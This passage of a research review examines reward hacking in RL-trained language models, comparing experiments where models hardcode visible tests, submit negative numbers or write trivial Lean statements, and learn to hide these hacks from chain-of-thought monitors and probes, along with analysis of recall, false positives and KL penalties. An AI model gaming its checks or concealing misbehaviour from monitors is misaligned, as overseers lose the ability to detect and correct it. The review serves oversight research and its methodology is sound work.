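However, at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3% more problems than models trained with the penalty, probably because GRPO applies a mistaken penalty to every part of a legitimate answer.

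Penalties worked less well in the later paper. Across ten seeds of 400 steps each, most runs still hacked under a straightforward penalty from a probe or a judge. The extra seeds and steps may account for some of the difference, but the monitors were also built with less information about the hack. In the first study, the researchers trained the probe on hacks from this environment, and the judge's prompt listed replacing the evaluation function as an example of hacking. In the second, the researchers trained the standard probe on other datasets and gave the judge only a generic description of reward hacking, as a developer who doesn't yet know about a flaw would have to do. When they instead trained a probe on hacks from the environment, it suppressed hacking.

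Easier problems reduced hacking here too. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the standard problem set, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set where it initially solved 49% of the problems.

Neither study tests hidden reasoning. Qwen3-4B can write a chain of thought before answering, but the researchers turned this thinking mode off in both studies, in the first to save money. The judges read the answer and the probes read activations. The results therefore show how well monitors work when training rewards a model for satisfying them, but not whether the model would have stopped mentioning its hacks in its reasoning, because it wrote none. Turning thinking on could also change the starting rate and the time to discovery. Wong and colleagues list that experiment as future work.

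### Why the flag rate misleads

Once every answer has a true label and a verdict from the monitor, researchers can calculate the hacking rate, monitor recall, flag rate and false positive rate. The flag rate is the share of all answers that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of hack-free answers that it flags.

The flag rate is the easiest to collect, since it needs no true labels, but very different models can have the same one. Suppose three models each write 1,000 answers:

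| | Hacks | Flagged hacks | Flagged answers that are not hacks | Flag rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 60 | 0 | 6% | 10% |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6% | Undefined |

Model A hacks in most of its answers and the monitor misses 540 of them. Model B hacks occasionally and the monitor catches every hack. Model C never hacks, and all its flags are false alarms. The general relationship is:

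flag rate = recall × hacking rate + false positive rate × (1 − hacking rate)

A measure that includes the hacking rate can still mislead if it uses the flag rate in place of recall. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimates missed misbehaviour by multiplying the share of all answers that the monitor did not flag by the rate of misbehaviour. This is correct only if flags and misbehaviour are independent, but a useful monitor flags misbehaving answers more often than others. For Model B, the formula gives 0.94 × 0.06, or about 5.6% of answers, even though the monitor missed nothing.

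Recall is not enough either, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Researchers also cannot measure false alarms on a sample that contains only bad answers, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes of its own sets of flawed reasoning. Accuracy, the share of all answers that the monitor labels correctly, can hide false alarms too. The judge in the first LeetCode study caught about 85 to 95% of hacks during training but had an accuracy of about 50%. Together, these figures imply that it flagged roughly half or more of the answers that were not hacks, which probably contributed to the model's weaker coding under that judge.

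One remedy is a combined score such as g-mean², used in OpenAI's monitorability tests, which combines recall with the share of acceptable answers that the monitor leaves alone. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that a monitor that always or never flags scores 0. But a combined score can hide a change in one of its parts. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit instructions with subtler nudges. In one setting, recall was 11 percentage points higher with explicit instructions, but g-mean² was only 0.01 higher because false positives also increased. Reporting recall and false positives separately avoids this problem.

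Recall also becomes uncertain when few hacks remain. If a model hacks five times and the monitor catches all five, the measured recall is 100%, but a monitor with a true recall of 55% would also catch all five about one time in twenty. If the penalty nearly eliminates hacking, a reliable estimate of recall may require many more evaluation answers.

### What a reproduction has to report

A convincing reproduction of obfuscated hacking should report at least:

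- the model's hacking rate before reinforcement learning, measured after any fine-tuning on examples or documents, and with the same prompt that training uses;
- everything that helped the model find the flaw, and whether any of it showed or encouraged disguised reasoning;
- the hacking rate and the honest solve rate over the course of training, both based on the true reward;
- the same figures for runs with the flaw removed and for runs with the flaw but no monitor penalty;
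- what the monitor reads, what its prompt or training data reveals about the flaw, and the size of the penalty relative to the task reward;
- monitor recall and the false positive rate at several points in training, with the number of hacks behind each figure, for runs with and without the penalty;
- the recall of at least one monitor that played no part in training;
- the result of every seed, as well as the average.

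A second monitor is a useful check, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% in three runs, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34% on the same runs. Results for individual seeds also matter, because an average can be far from every run. In the first LeetCode study, most monitored runs ended with either almost no hacking or hacking in 40 to 60% of answers, and one set of three runs averaged 15%.

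Collecting this much evidence is affordable with a small model. Wong and colleagues put the cost of one run, including recording activations, at about $60. Running ten seeds in each of three conditions (flaw removed, flaw alone, and flaw with a penalty) would therefore cost about $1,800, although turning thinking on would raise the cost by lengthening the responses.

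## What 7-billion-parameter models did when a monitor read their reasoning

Anwar and colleagues ran a comparison that the LeetCode studies had left to future work, using models that wrote a chain of thought and a monitor that read it. On each of three flawed tasks, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on the task reward alone, on the task reward with a monitor penalty, and on the true reward. On all three tasks, the penalised models were still hacking in more than 70% of their answers at the end of training, and the monitor missed at least 60% of those hacks.

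### Three tasks and their flaws

The coding task is the one from the earlier example, with two visible tests and a third that is hidden. Its exercises come from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems.

The mathematics task uses problems from the BigMath collection. Its grader accepts the correct answer or any negative number, while the true reward requires the correct answer. To encourage hacking, the researchers kept only the 61,982 problems that an older model, Llama 3 8B, solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts.

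In the third task, the model translates a mathematical statement from ordinary language into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It doesn't have to prove the statement. The task reward only requires the translation to compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed, so a model can earn the reward with a trivial statement unrelated to the original. The true reward also requires a language model to judge that the translation means the same as the original.

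That judge can make mistakes, so the true reward for Lean is less certain than a test result. The hacking rate also includes ordinary translation mistakes. Even before training, the model often dropped a condition or replaced a general quantity with a specific number, and these count as hacks if the translation compiles.

The coding and mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the Lean runs from a version of the same model specialised for code. All used GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt and lasted 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The monitor was a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that the coding and mathematics runs started from. It received the problem and the reasoning, but not the answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. In the coding task, the monitor's reward was 1 for unflagged reasoning and 0.5 for no reasoning, so a model could not get the full reward by leaving its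 reasoning blank.

### Hacking on MBPP fell, then returned

When the researchers trained on the task reward alone, the coding model hacked in about 96% of its answers. It did so openly, and the monitor correctly judged about 92% of answers.

With the monitor penalty, hacking became less common for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps. The model then learned to hack without being flagged, and hacking increased again. By the end, it hacked in 72% of its answers and the monitor was right about only 28%. The penalty for a flag was twice the maximum reward from the visible tests, and the fall and rise in hacking is consistent with the earlier reward calculation for a penalty of that size.

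The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. The MBPP and BigMath figures come from three seeds. The final Lean figures come from two, although the paper describes its Lean training curves as averages of three.

| Task | Training reward | Hacking rate | True pass rate | Monitor accuracy | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task reward | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 92–97% |
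| MBPP | Task reward with penalty | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 1–40% |
| MBPP | True reward | 7.0% | 78.3% | 92.1% | Not determined |
| BigMath | Task reward | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 31–32% |
| BigMath | Task reward with penalty | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3–7% |
| BigMath | True reward | 2.6% | 23.6% | 90.2% | Not determined |
| Lean 4 | Task reward | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 1–19% |
| Lean 4 | Task reward with penalty | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0–1% |
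| Lean 4 | True reward | 7.2% | 34.1% | 78.7% | Not determined |

Anwar and colleagues report the monitor's accuracy but not its recall. The accuracy and the hacking rate together put bounds on recall. In the penalised MBPP runs, 28.0% of answers were not hacks. If the monitor flagged none of these, they account for almost all of its correct verdicts, and it caught only about 1% of hacks. If it flagged all of them, its correct verdicts were all on hacks, and it caught 40% of hacks. Recall was probably near the low end, because the penalty also trains the model to avoid flags when it isn't hacking. With a false positive rate of 10%, for example, recall would be about 5%.

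The penalty reduced total hacking by about 24 percentage points but increased hidden hacking. Without the penalty, the monitor misjudged 7.5% of answers, so missed hacks made up at most 7.5% of answers. With the penalty, 72.0% of answers were hacks and the monitor judged only 28.5% of answers correctly, so missed hacks made up at least 43.5%.

Ordinary bugs can explain only a small part of this. Only 7% of the answers from models trained on the true reward were programs that passed the visible tests and failed the third. The penalised runs varied more than the others, with a standard deviation of about 9 points in both the hacking rate and monitor accuracy, but the 64-point fall in accuracy is far larger than that.

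Inability to do the exercises doesn't explain the hacking, because training on the true reward from the same starting point produced honest solutions to 78% of them. An honest solution with unflagged reasoning also earned the same reward as a concealed hack. A likely reason for the hacking is that a model that hardcodes the visible answers almost always earns the task reward, whereas an honest attempt sometimes fails. The penalised models passed the visible tests in 97% of their answers, compared with 85% for the models trained on the true reward.

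### How much the initial fine-tuning matters

The coding model had learned to hack before reinforcement learning began. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve 150 MBPP problems with code that would pass only the visible tests. They sampled eight solutions per problem, kept those that passed the visible tests but failed the third, hidden test, and fine-tuned the model on them for three epochs.

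These runs therefore cannot show that reward alone would have led the model to hack, though other evidence suggests that it could have. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a similar MBPP task without this preparation, and in their one run without a monitor, it hacked in 98% of its answers.

Fine-tuning on hacks can have effects that only appear later, so a low hacking rate right after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the examples had no effect. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on data from their own flawed task, continued with reinforcement learning on it, and then measured hacking on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after both stages. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

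The fine-tuning is less of a problem for the result about concealment. The runs trained on task reward alone started from the same fine-tuned model, and the monitor still caught at least 92% of their hacks. The fine-tuning examples alone did not make hacking hard to detect, so the penalty is the best explanation for the difference. The examples could still have made it easier for the model to learn concealment once the penalty applied. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with a model that had never seen them.

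### BigMath and Lean 4: poor monitoring without a penalty

On the other two tasks, monitor accuracy fell sharply under the task reward alone, to 32% on BigMath and 16% on Lean. Adding the penalty reduced it further, to 6% and 1%. Hidden hacking grew as a result, with missed hacks on BigMath rising from about 68% of all answers to at least 90%.

The penalty slowed the spread of hacking on both tasks but did not prevent it. By the end of training, the BigMath models hacked almost as often with the penalty as without it. The Lean models hacked more often with the penalty, in 98% of answers compared with 85% without it.

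These results are weaker evidence that a penalty causes concealment, because much of the hacking was already hidden without one, but they show that the penalty made monitoring worse. A developer who saw only the penalised runs would probably blame the penalty for all of the hidden hacking, even though the task reward alone had produced most of it.

On Lean, the model hacked more with the penalty, even though the penalty was meant to discourage hacking. About 99% of translations compiled with or without it, but the share that were also faithful fell from 13.6% to 0.6%. False alarms may be the cause. In runs trained on the true reward, the monitor was wrong about 21% of answers, but only 7% were hacks. At least 14% of answers were therefore false alarms, which is about 15% of the answers that were not hacks. In the penalised runs, the monitor flagged fewer than 1% of hacks. If it flagged honest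 reasoning as often in these runs as in the true-reward runs, a faithful translation earned less on average than a concealed hack, and the penalty pushed the model towards hacking.

The researchers gave the Lean model no examples of hacks and no hints about the flaw. But they told the BigMath model in its system prompt that the system valued solutions with negative numbers and would reward them more highly, so the BigMath runs show little about whether a model would discover this flaw unaided.

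The hints don't explain why the hack was missing from the reasoning, since nothing in the prompt told the model to leave it out. In one response from a penalised run, the model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning but still submitted a negative number. The correct answer would have earned the same task reward, so the model gained nothing from that hack. It seems to have learned to give negative answers whether or not it could solve the problem.

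### Readable reasoning that still misled the monitor

Anwar and colleagues checked whether models that hide their hacking write garbled reasoning. They had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, score the final models' reasoning for legibility and coverage, using the scoring instructions from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

The top legibility score, 4, requires reasoning that is entirely understandable and in the same language as the prompt. A coverage score of 2 means several important steps are missing, and a 0 means none of the necessary steps are present.

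| Task | Legibility without penalty | Legibility with penalty | Coverage without penalty | Coverage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| BigMath | 3.97 | 3.95 | 2.13 | 3.27 |
| Lean 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Legibility stayed close to the maximum in every setting, so a person could easily read the reasoning that misled the monitor. Coverage increased on MBPP and BigMath when the researchers added the penalty, even though monitor accuracy fell. On MBPP, the reasoning produced without the penalty revealed the hacks despite its lower coverage score.

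This result is less strange given that the scores don't measure whether the reasoning matches the final answer. *A Pragmatic Way* explicitly treats that separately, and its instructions for coverage do not penalise reasoning that contradicts the answer. A model can therefore score well by reasoning carefully about a problem and then submitting an answer that doesn't follow from that reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues also used the scores outside the conditions they were meant for. *A Pragmatic Way* recommends scoring only correct answers to tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. The steps that lead to a correct answer are also the steps that solve the problem, but the steps that lead to a hack are not, so a grader can give credit for honest-looking steps that had little to do with the submitted answer.

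*A Pragmatic Way* presents the scores as a measure of how readable and complete a model's reasoning is by default, to be used alongside tests with deliberately evasive models. Here, a developer who tracked only legibility and coverage would have concluded that the penalty left monitoring unchanged or improved it. Reasoning length would have been equally misleading, because on MBPP the models trained with the task reward and the penalty wrote the longest reasoning of any group, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

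### Results with other models

Anwar and colleagues repeated the MBPP experiment with three more models: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled reasoning model. All three ended up hacking, both when trained on the task reward alone and when the penalty was added. For SmolLM3 and the DeepSeek model, the initial fine-tuning included one honest solution for every hack, so the pattern does not depend on fine-tuning a model only on hacks first.

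On BigMath, the DeepSeek model hacked in nearly all its answers, both with and without the penalty. The smaller Qwen model also hacked heavily in both conditions, but its penalised runs became unstable after about 800 steps. SmolLM3 could not keep to the required answer format, so the researchers abandoned its runs.

The DeepSeek results extend the finding to a distilled reasoning model, but they do not test a hack that requires reasoning, because writing a negative number takes as little reasoning as hardcoding does. On MBPP, reasoning barely helped even with solving problems legitimately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 69.4% of the training problems in one attempt when it reasoned first and 68.4% when it didn't. Reasoning helped more on BigMath, where the model solved 34% of 100 sampled problems at least once in four attempts with reasoning and 16% without.

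For Lean, the researchers used Gemma-4-12B-IT, a larger model from a different family. They compared the first and last 20 batches of training, averaged over three seeds:

| Training reward | Hacking rate | True pass rate | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 5.6% → 83.2% | 16.5% → 10.4% | 73.5% → 17.1% |
| Task reward with penalty | 5.6% → 97.6% | 16.5% → 0.6% | 68.0% → 1.9% |

Gemma's final figures are very close to the Qwen model's. The penalty unexpectedly led to more hacking in both models, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote few unfaithful translations that compiled, as its low starting rate shows. The behaviour became common during training, with no examples or hints.

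The replications cover several model families, but one research group ran them all, with the same tasks and basic design. Other groups could afford to repeat them, because the paper's more than 240 reinforcement learning runs cost an estimated $100 each.

### Changing the monitor or its prompt

A 7-billion-parameter monitor is weak, and the BigMath version was also not told that the grader accepted negative numbers. Its instructions covered only shortcuts and suspicious patterns in general. Some of its failures might therefore be due more to these limitations than to the reasoning it read.

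The researchers tested this by replacing it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The change made little difference on MBPP. The penalty delayed hacking, but the model eventually paired reasonable-looking reasoning with hacks again.

On BigMath, the new monitor at first flagged 53.1% of the responses that were not hacks. The researchers rewrote its prompt, checking the changes on 1,000 saved responses. The new prompt described the grader's flaw and told the monitor to flag a response only if its reasoning contained clear evidence of exploiting that flaw. This reduced the false positive rate to 13.4%, close to the Qwen monitor's 9.6% on the same responses.

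With the rewritten prompt, the penalty kept hacking low in two of three seeds, while monitor accuracy stayed high and the models solved about as many problems as those trained on the true reward. In the third seed, nearly every answer became a hack and monitor accuracy collapsed, as with the Qwen monitor.

This is the best outcome a monitor penalty achieved by itself in these experiments. The researchers changed the monitor model and its prompt together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Telling the monitor about the flaw probably helped, as it seemed to in the LeetCode experiments, but a developer who knows about the flaw could usually fix the grader instead.

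Two other prompt changes had limited effects. The researchers tested the more lenient MBPP prompt mentioned earlier only on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the separate equations experiment, they added a warning to the monitor's prompt about the way models had been misleading it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then took much longer to adapt, but by the end it still fooled the monitor in 90% of cases.

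All of these monitors had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a much stronger one might recover some of the lost recall. But if the model writes the same kind of reasoning before hacks as before honest answers, no monitor that sees only the prompt and the reasoning can tell the two apart. Testing this would require running stronger monitors on the penalised models' reasoning.

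## Unspoken cheating when nothing penalises the reasoning

A model can leave a hack out of its reasoning even when training puts no pressure on it to do so. To know what a monitor penalty adds, researchers have to measure how much hidden hacking the same training produces without it. As a share of all answers,

hidden hacking = hacking rate × (1 − monitor recall)

Suppose a penalised model hacks in 80% of its answers and the monitor catches 10% of those hacks, so 72% of its answers contain hidden hacks. If the same training without the penalty leads to hacking in 90% of answers, and the monitor catches 40% of those hacks, the baseline rate of hidden hacking is 54%. The penalty then accounts for only 18 of the 72 percentage points. The baseline can be high in practice, as in Anwar and colleagues' BigMath and Lean runs, where the task reward alone produced most of the hidden hacking.

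### Hidden hacking under ordinary training

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* measures this baseline in gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. The researchers trained each model on three tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded longer answers. In another, the model scored two equally good responses and was rewarded for preferring the one by Google's Gemini to the one by Anthropic's Claude. The third, a coding task, rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

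The models were trained without a monitor. By the end, they hacked in 87% of their answers on average, and a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna flagged only 18% of the hacks. These averages imply that roughly 70% of all answers contained hidden hacks.

The researchers also trained control models on the true reward, to allow for failures that would have happened anyway. On the coding task, 67% of gpt-oss-20b's answers met the definition of a hack, compared with 15% for its control. The flawed reward therefore accounts for about 78% of its hacks, and a monitor that flagged that share would get full credit for recall. Even so, no model scored above 0.31 out of 1 on the combined measure of recall and false alarms. A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored only 0.09 lower on average, so the reasoning is probably a bigger cause of the low scores than the monitor.

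These rewards were more extreme than an incomplete test because a fully correct program earned nothing, so the high hacking rates are unsurprising. The models often kept reasoning about the task as stated while their answers went against it, which is a more informative result. *Reward Misspecification* also cites earlier work reporting that supervising only a model's output can make its reasoning less revealing.

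Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used a flaw closer to the ones in the small-model experiments. They gave Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model faulty programs to repair and rewarded it for passing visible tests. It soon passed nearly all of them, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. The model increasingly submitted lookup tables, which list the answers to the visible tests, but it almost never included one in its reasoning. A 12-billion-parameter version behaved similarly.

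Hardcoding was easy to see in Anwar and colleagues' unpenalised MBPP runs, so the type of hack alone does not determine how visible it is. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because Jia and colleagues searched the reasoning for lookup code. They would not have counted a model that wrote "I will hardcode the answers" without any code, though a monitor would probably have flagged it.

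Models can also become less open about what influenced their answers during ordinary training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints when testing it. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint it had followed. A baseline rate of unspoken cheating measured before training could therefore be too low, so researchers need to compare a penalised run with an unpenalised run of the same length.

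The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models often reveal hacks that take several steps of reasoning and a lot of exploration, but frequently leave simpler ones unmentioned. Most of the hacks in the small-model experiments are simple, so unspoken cheating should be common there even when nothing penalises the reasoning.

### Hidden hacks without reinforcement learning

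Some models produce hidden hacks before being trained on a flawed reward. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct HumanEval problems with deliberately wrong visible tests, and counted an answer as a hack if it passed those tests. They sampled about 5,000 answers without a system prompt or any encouragement to hack.

Claude Sonnet 4 monitored the reasoning and missed around 400 possible hacks. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then scored how openly the reasoning acknowledged the wrong tests. Of 432 scored responses, 130 fell in the two least open categories. Another 76 fell in the most open category, so Sonnet 4 had overlooked some clear admissions.

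In a separate evaluation on all 164 problems, the untrained model hacked in 4.7% of its answers, and Sonnet caught 49.7% of the hacks. There were only about 31 hacks in total, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from one third to two thirds. Passing a wrong test can also be a way of obeying the user, who supplied the test.

The researchers also tried 11 system prompts. The table shows four of them, with the hidden hacking rate calculated from the other two figures.

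| What the system prompt encouraged | Hacking rate | Monitor recall | Hidden hacks, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the logic carefully | 3.7% | 41.7% | 2.2% |
| Avoiding hardcoding | 4.0% | 61.5% | 1.5% |
| Trusting the tests over the description | 6.8% | 72.7% | 1.9% |
| Hardcoding | 23.1% | 93.7% | 1.5% |

Recall more than doubled between the first row and the last, but hidden hacks stayed at around 2% of answers. When the model was encouraged to hardcode, most of the added hacks were ones the monitor could detect. If researchers measure recall after prompting a model to hack, they may get a reassuring figure that is weak evidence about the hacks it produces unprompted.

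### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

While studying whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour, Golechha and colleagues found signs that the KL penalty, a common training setting, can affect how openly a model hacks.

The researchers trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, on competition problems from CodeContests. To make honest success rare, they removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, and it scored only about 5% on the rest. Three flaws in the environment let a program cheat. It could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to show failures as passes.

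Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO skips groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, and it lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, which encourages exploration. A response earned up to 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the required format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

In the main experiments, where the system prompt described the hacks and forbade them, the researchers trained each model with a KL coefficient, β, of 0 (no KL penalty), 0.005 or 0.02.

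Olmo-32B learned to hack the tests both without a KL penalty and with a KL coefficient of 0.02. Without the penalty, it tended to reason about the hack before using it. With the penalty, its reasoning more often described a real attempt to solve the problem, but its answer still hacked the tests.

An appendix compares two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in the KL coefficient. Their hacking rates were similar, but the run with a coefficient of 0.02 had substantially more unfaithful reasoning, even though the system prompt in both runs stressed that the reasoning must match the output. Golechha and colleagues did not claim that the KL penalty caused the difference, because they had not explored it with more seeds.

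The same team later repeated the Olmo-32B comparison with three seeds, and the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the KL penalty. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B once under each condition, and its unfaithfulness rate was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The effect now looks more reliable for Olmo-32B, but the Qwen result again shows that much hidden hacking can occur without any special pressure.

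### Finding mentions of a hack

The conclusion depends partly on how the researchers decided whether the reasoning mentioned a hack. During training, they tracked mentions with a regular expression, a rule that searches text for set terms. This takes little enough compute to run on every response, but it can count cases where the model names a hack only to reject it, which is especially likely when the system prompt has just named the hack and forbidden it. It can also miss a hack described in words that are not on the list.

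A search for terms also cannot show which part of the reasoning led to the answer. On closer inspection, the team found that the GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive stretches of reasoning, only one of which described the hack. The search counted the response as mentioning the hack, although the other stretch contained no sign of it.

To compare unfaithfulness, Golechha and colleagues ran CoT monitors on the responses after training. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning, or if it reasoned about hacking and then did not hack. Unfaithfulness is therefore not quite the same as the share of hacks a monitor misses. The two should be close when a model hacks in nearly every answer, because few answers can then be of the second kind.

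The KL penalty is apparently not necessary for Olmo-32B to hack silently. In one set of runs, which followed a procedure that set the KL coefficient to 0, the researchers mistakenly combined the documents about the hacks with hints in the prompt. Olmo-32B learned to hack without mentioning it, while mentions rose along with hacking in the other three models. But the evidence for this comes only from the search for terms.

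### How a KL penalty could hide a hack

A KL penalty lowers the training objective by β times the divergence between the model being trained, π, and a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With z for the reasoning and o for the answer, the divergence D for a prompt x has two parts:

D(π(z, o | x) ‖ π_ref(z, o | x)) = D(π(z | x) ‖ π_ref(z | x)) + E_z[ D(π(o | x, z) ‖ π_ref(o | x, z)) ]

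The first term on the right depends only on the reasoning. A KL penalty therefore puts direct pressure on the reasoning, even when the task reward depends only on the answer.

One possible explanation is that, early in training, a model that reasons about a hack is more likely to carry it out, so reward reinforces that reasoning. With only three hacks that work on every problem, the model may soon memorise one and use it regardless of what it has written beforehand. Reward would then stop reinforcing discussion of the hack, while the KL penalty would pull the model's reasoning back towards the reference model's. Since the reference model usually reasons about solving the problem, the trained model would do the same and still use the hack.

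The hypothesis is incomplete, because the KL penalty also applies to the answer. A reference model rarely follows honest reasoning with a hack, so that combination is costly as well. Whether the penalty favours hidden or open hacking depends on which is more common in the reference model. If training found the best trade-off between reward and divergence for each prompt separately, the result would be

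π*(z, o | x) ∝ π_ref(z, o | x) · exp(R / β)

Two responses that earn the same reward R would then keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model. The table applies this to a hard problem and an easy one, using invented numbers. Both cases have no monitor penalty and give the same reward to every response that passes the tests.

| Response that passes the tests | Hard problem: reference model, per 100,000 responses | Hard problem: share after training | Easy problem: reference model, per 100,000 responses | Easy problem: share after training |
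|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 5 | 11% | 60,000 | 99.9% |
| Hack mentioned in the reasoning | 10 | 22% | 10 | Under 0.1% |
| Hack not mentioned | 30 | 67% | 30 | Under 0.1% |

(The shares are of passing responses. With a small β, these make up almost everything the model writes.)

On the hard problem, most of the trained model's answers are hidden hacks, because hidden hacks were the most common way for the reference model to pass. If the reference model had usually mentioned its rare hacks, the same penalty would have kept the trained model's hacks visible. Researchers could test this by sampling the reference model many times and checking whether its few hacks appear in its reasoning.

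Without a KL penalty, every mix of passing responses earns the same reward. The mix the model ends up with depends on how training unfolds, including which responses it happens to sample early on. Real training also falls short of the formula because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot adjust to each one separately.

One result supports the hypothesis. When the UK team applied the KL penalty only to the code, the unfaithfulness rate roughly halved. The reasoning could then move away from the reference model without penalty, and a hack is more probable under the reference model when the preceding reasoning announces it. The hypothesis does not explain why about half of the unfaithfulness remained.

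A model's reasoning may sometimes lead to a hack without mentioning it. *Reward Misspecification* describes a test in which an untrained model was given reasoning from models that had learned to exceed the word limit. The untrained model exceeded the limit about as often with this reasoning as with reasoning that openly stated the reward. The less explicit reasoning tended to list many topics to cover, which was enough to produce a long answer. The reasoning shaped the answer here, but the monitor often failed to recognise the hack in it.

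### When a KL penalty favours honesty

*The Obfuscation Atlas* seems at first to show the opposite, because its models became honest once the KL and detector penalties were high enough. Its experiments use a probe as the detector and a honeypot, an environment built from MBPP exercises that tempts a model to cheat. A KL coefficient of 0.1 reliably produced honest models. With high enough coefficients, the models also performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to hardcode.

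The two results are compatible if a KL penalty mainly preserves what the reference model already does. Capable models can solve most MBPP exercises honestly, so a model that stays close to the reference model keeps solving them that way, as in the easy problem above. The detector penalty also reduces the reward for hardcoding whenever the probe detects it. In the CodeContests environment, honest solutions were rare and nothing penalised hacking. The KL penalty could preserve the appearance of honest reasoning there, but it had few honest solutions to preserve. Golechha and colleagues found that models took longer to learn to hack with a higher KL coefficient, which fits this explanation.

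*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly concludes that a KL penalty holds a model to the base model's mix of rewarded answers, which helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise reach. In one of its settings, training without a KL penalty made hacks less common. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

A KL penalty may also do little to reduce hacking by itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to satisfy a language model judge, with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. The higher KL coefficient alone is therefore unlikely to explain the honest models in the MBPP honeypot, although the tasks were very different.

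KL coefficients from different studies are hard to compare. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that widely used public libraries calculate the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly, so some runs do not optimise the intended objective. A coefficient of 0.02 could therefore have a stronger or weaker effect in one study than in another.

An experiment with a monitor penalty therefore needs a control run with the same KL coefficient and reference model. If only the penalised run uses a KL penalty, some of the extra hidden hacking may come from the KL penalty. Training with and without each penalty, in all four combinations, would also show whether the two penalties together hide more hacking than their separate effects would suggest.

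## Why a low monitor score does not show that cheating has stopped

Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times against the same monitor, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In every run, the median score of the final model's answers was zero, the least suspicious score possible. One of the three models hacked in 16% of its answers, and the others in 88% and 94%. All three runs would have seemed equally successful to anyone who watched only the monitor's score.

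The runs used the MBPP coding task from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, with one visible test and two hidden tests per problem. The model had to write out its reasoning before its code. Training used GRPO for 120 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Hacking and probe evasion were common at this setting in the original experiments. The ten runs comprised three seeds for each of three monitors and one run without a monitor. Zhou and Tao then sampled 128 answers from each final model and ran the hidden tests on them.

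### What each monitor estimates

None of the three monitors is a language model that judges text, so the study doesn't directly test the kind of CoT monitor that Anwar and colleagues used.

One monitor is a probe that reads the model's activations at layer 29 and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the answer is to be a hack. Zhou and Tao fitted it on answers from the run without a monitor. During training, its score reduced the reward and also, through a term, pushed the activations directly towards the non-hacking side.

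The other two are prefix monitors, which estimate how early the model settles on its answer. A model that hardcodes the visible test can settle on its program before reasoning at all, while one that solves the problem may need to reason first. The monitor cuts the reasoning off at some point and has a frozen copy of the model write the answer from there. If the copy produces the model's final program, the model had probably settled on it by that point.

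The five-cut monitor does this after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the reasoning, with four attempts at each cut. Its score is the average share of matches, weighted towards the middle cuts. For example, if the copies matched 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 times, the score would be 0.5. The one-cut monitor uses only the cut at 25% and takes about a fifth of the computing.

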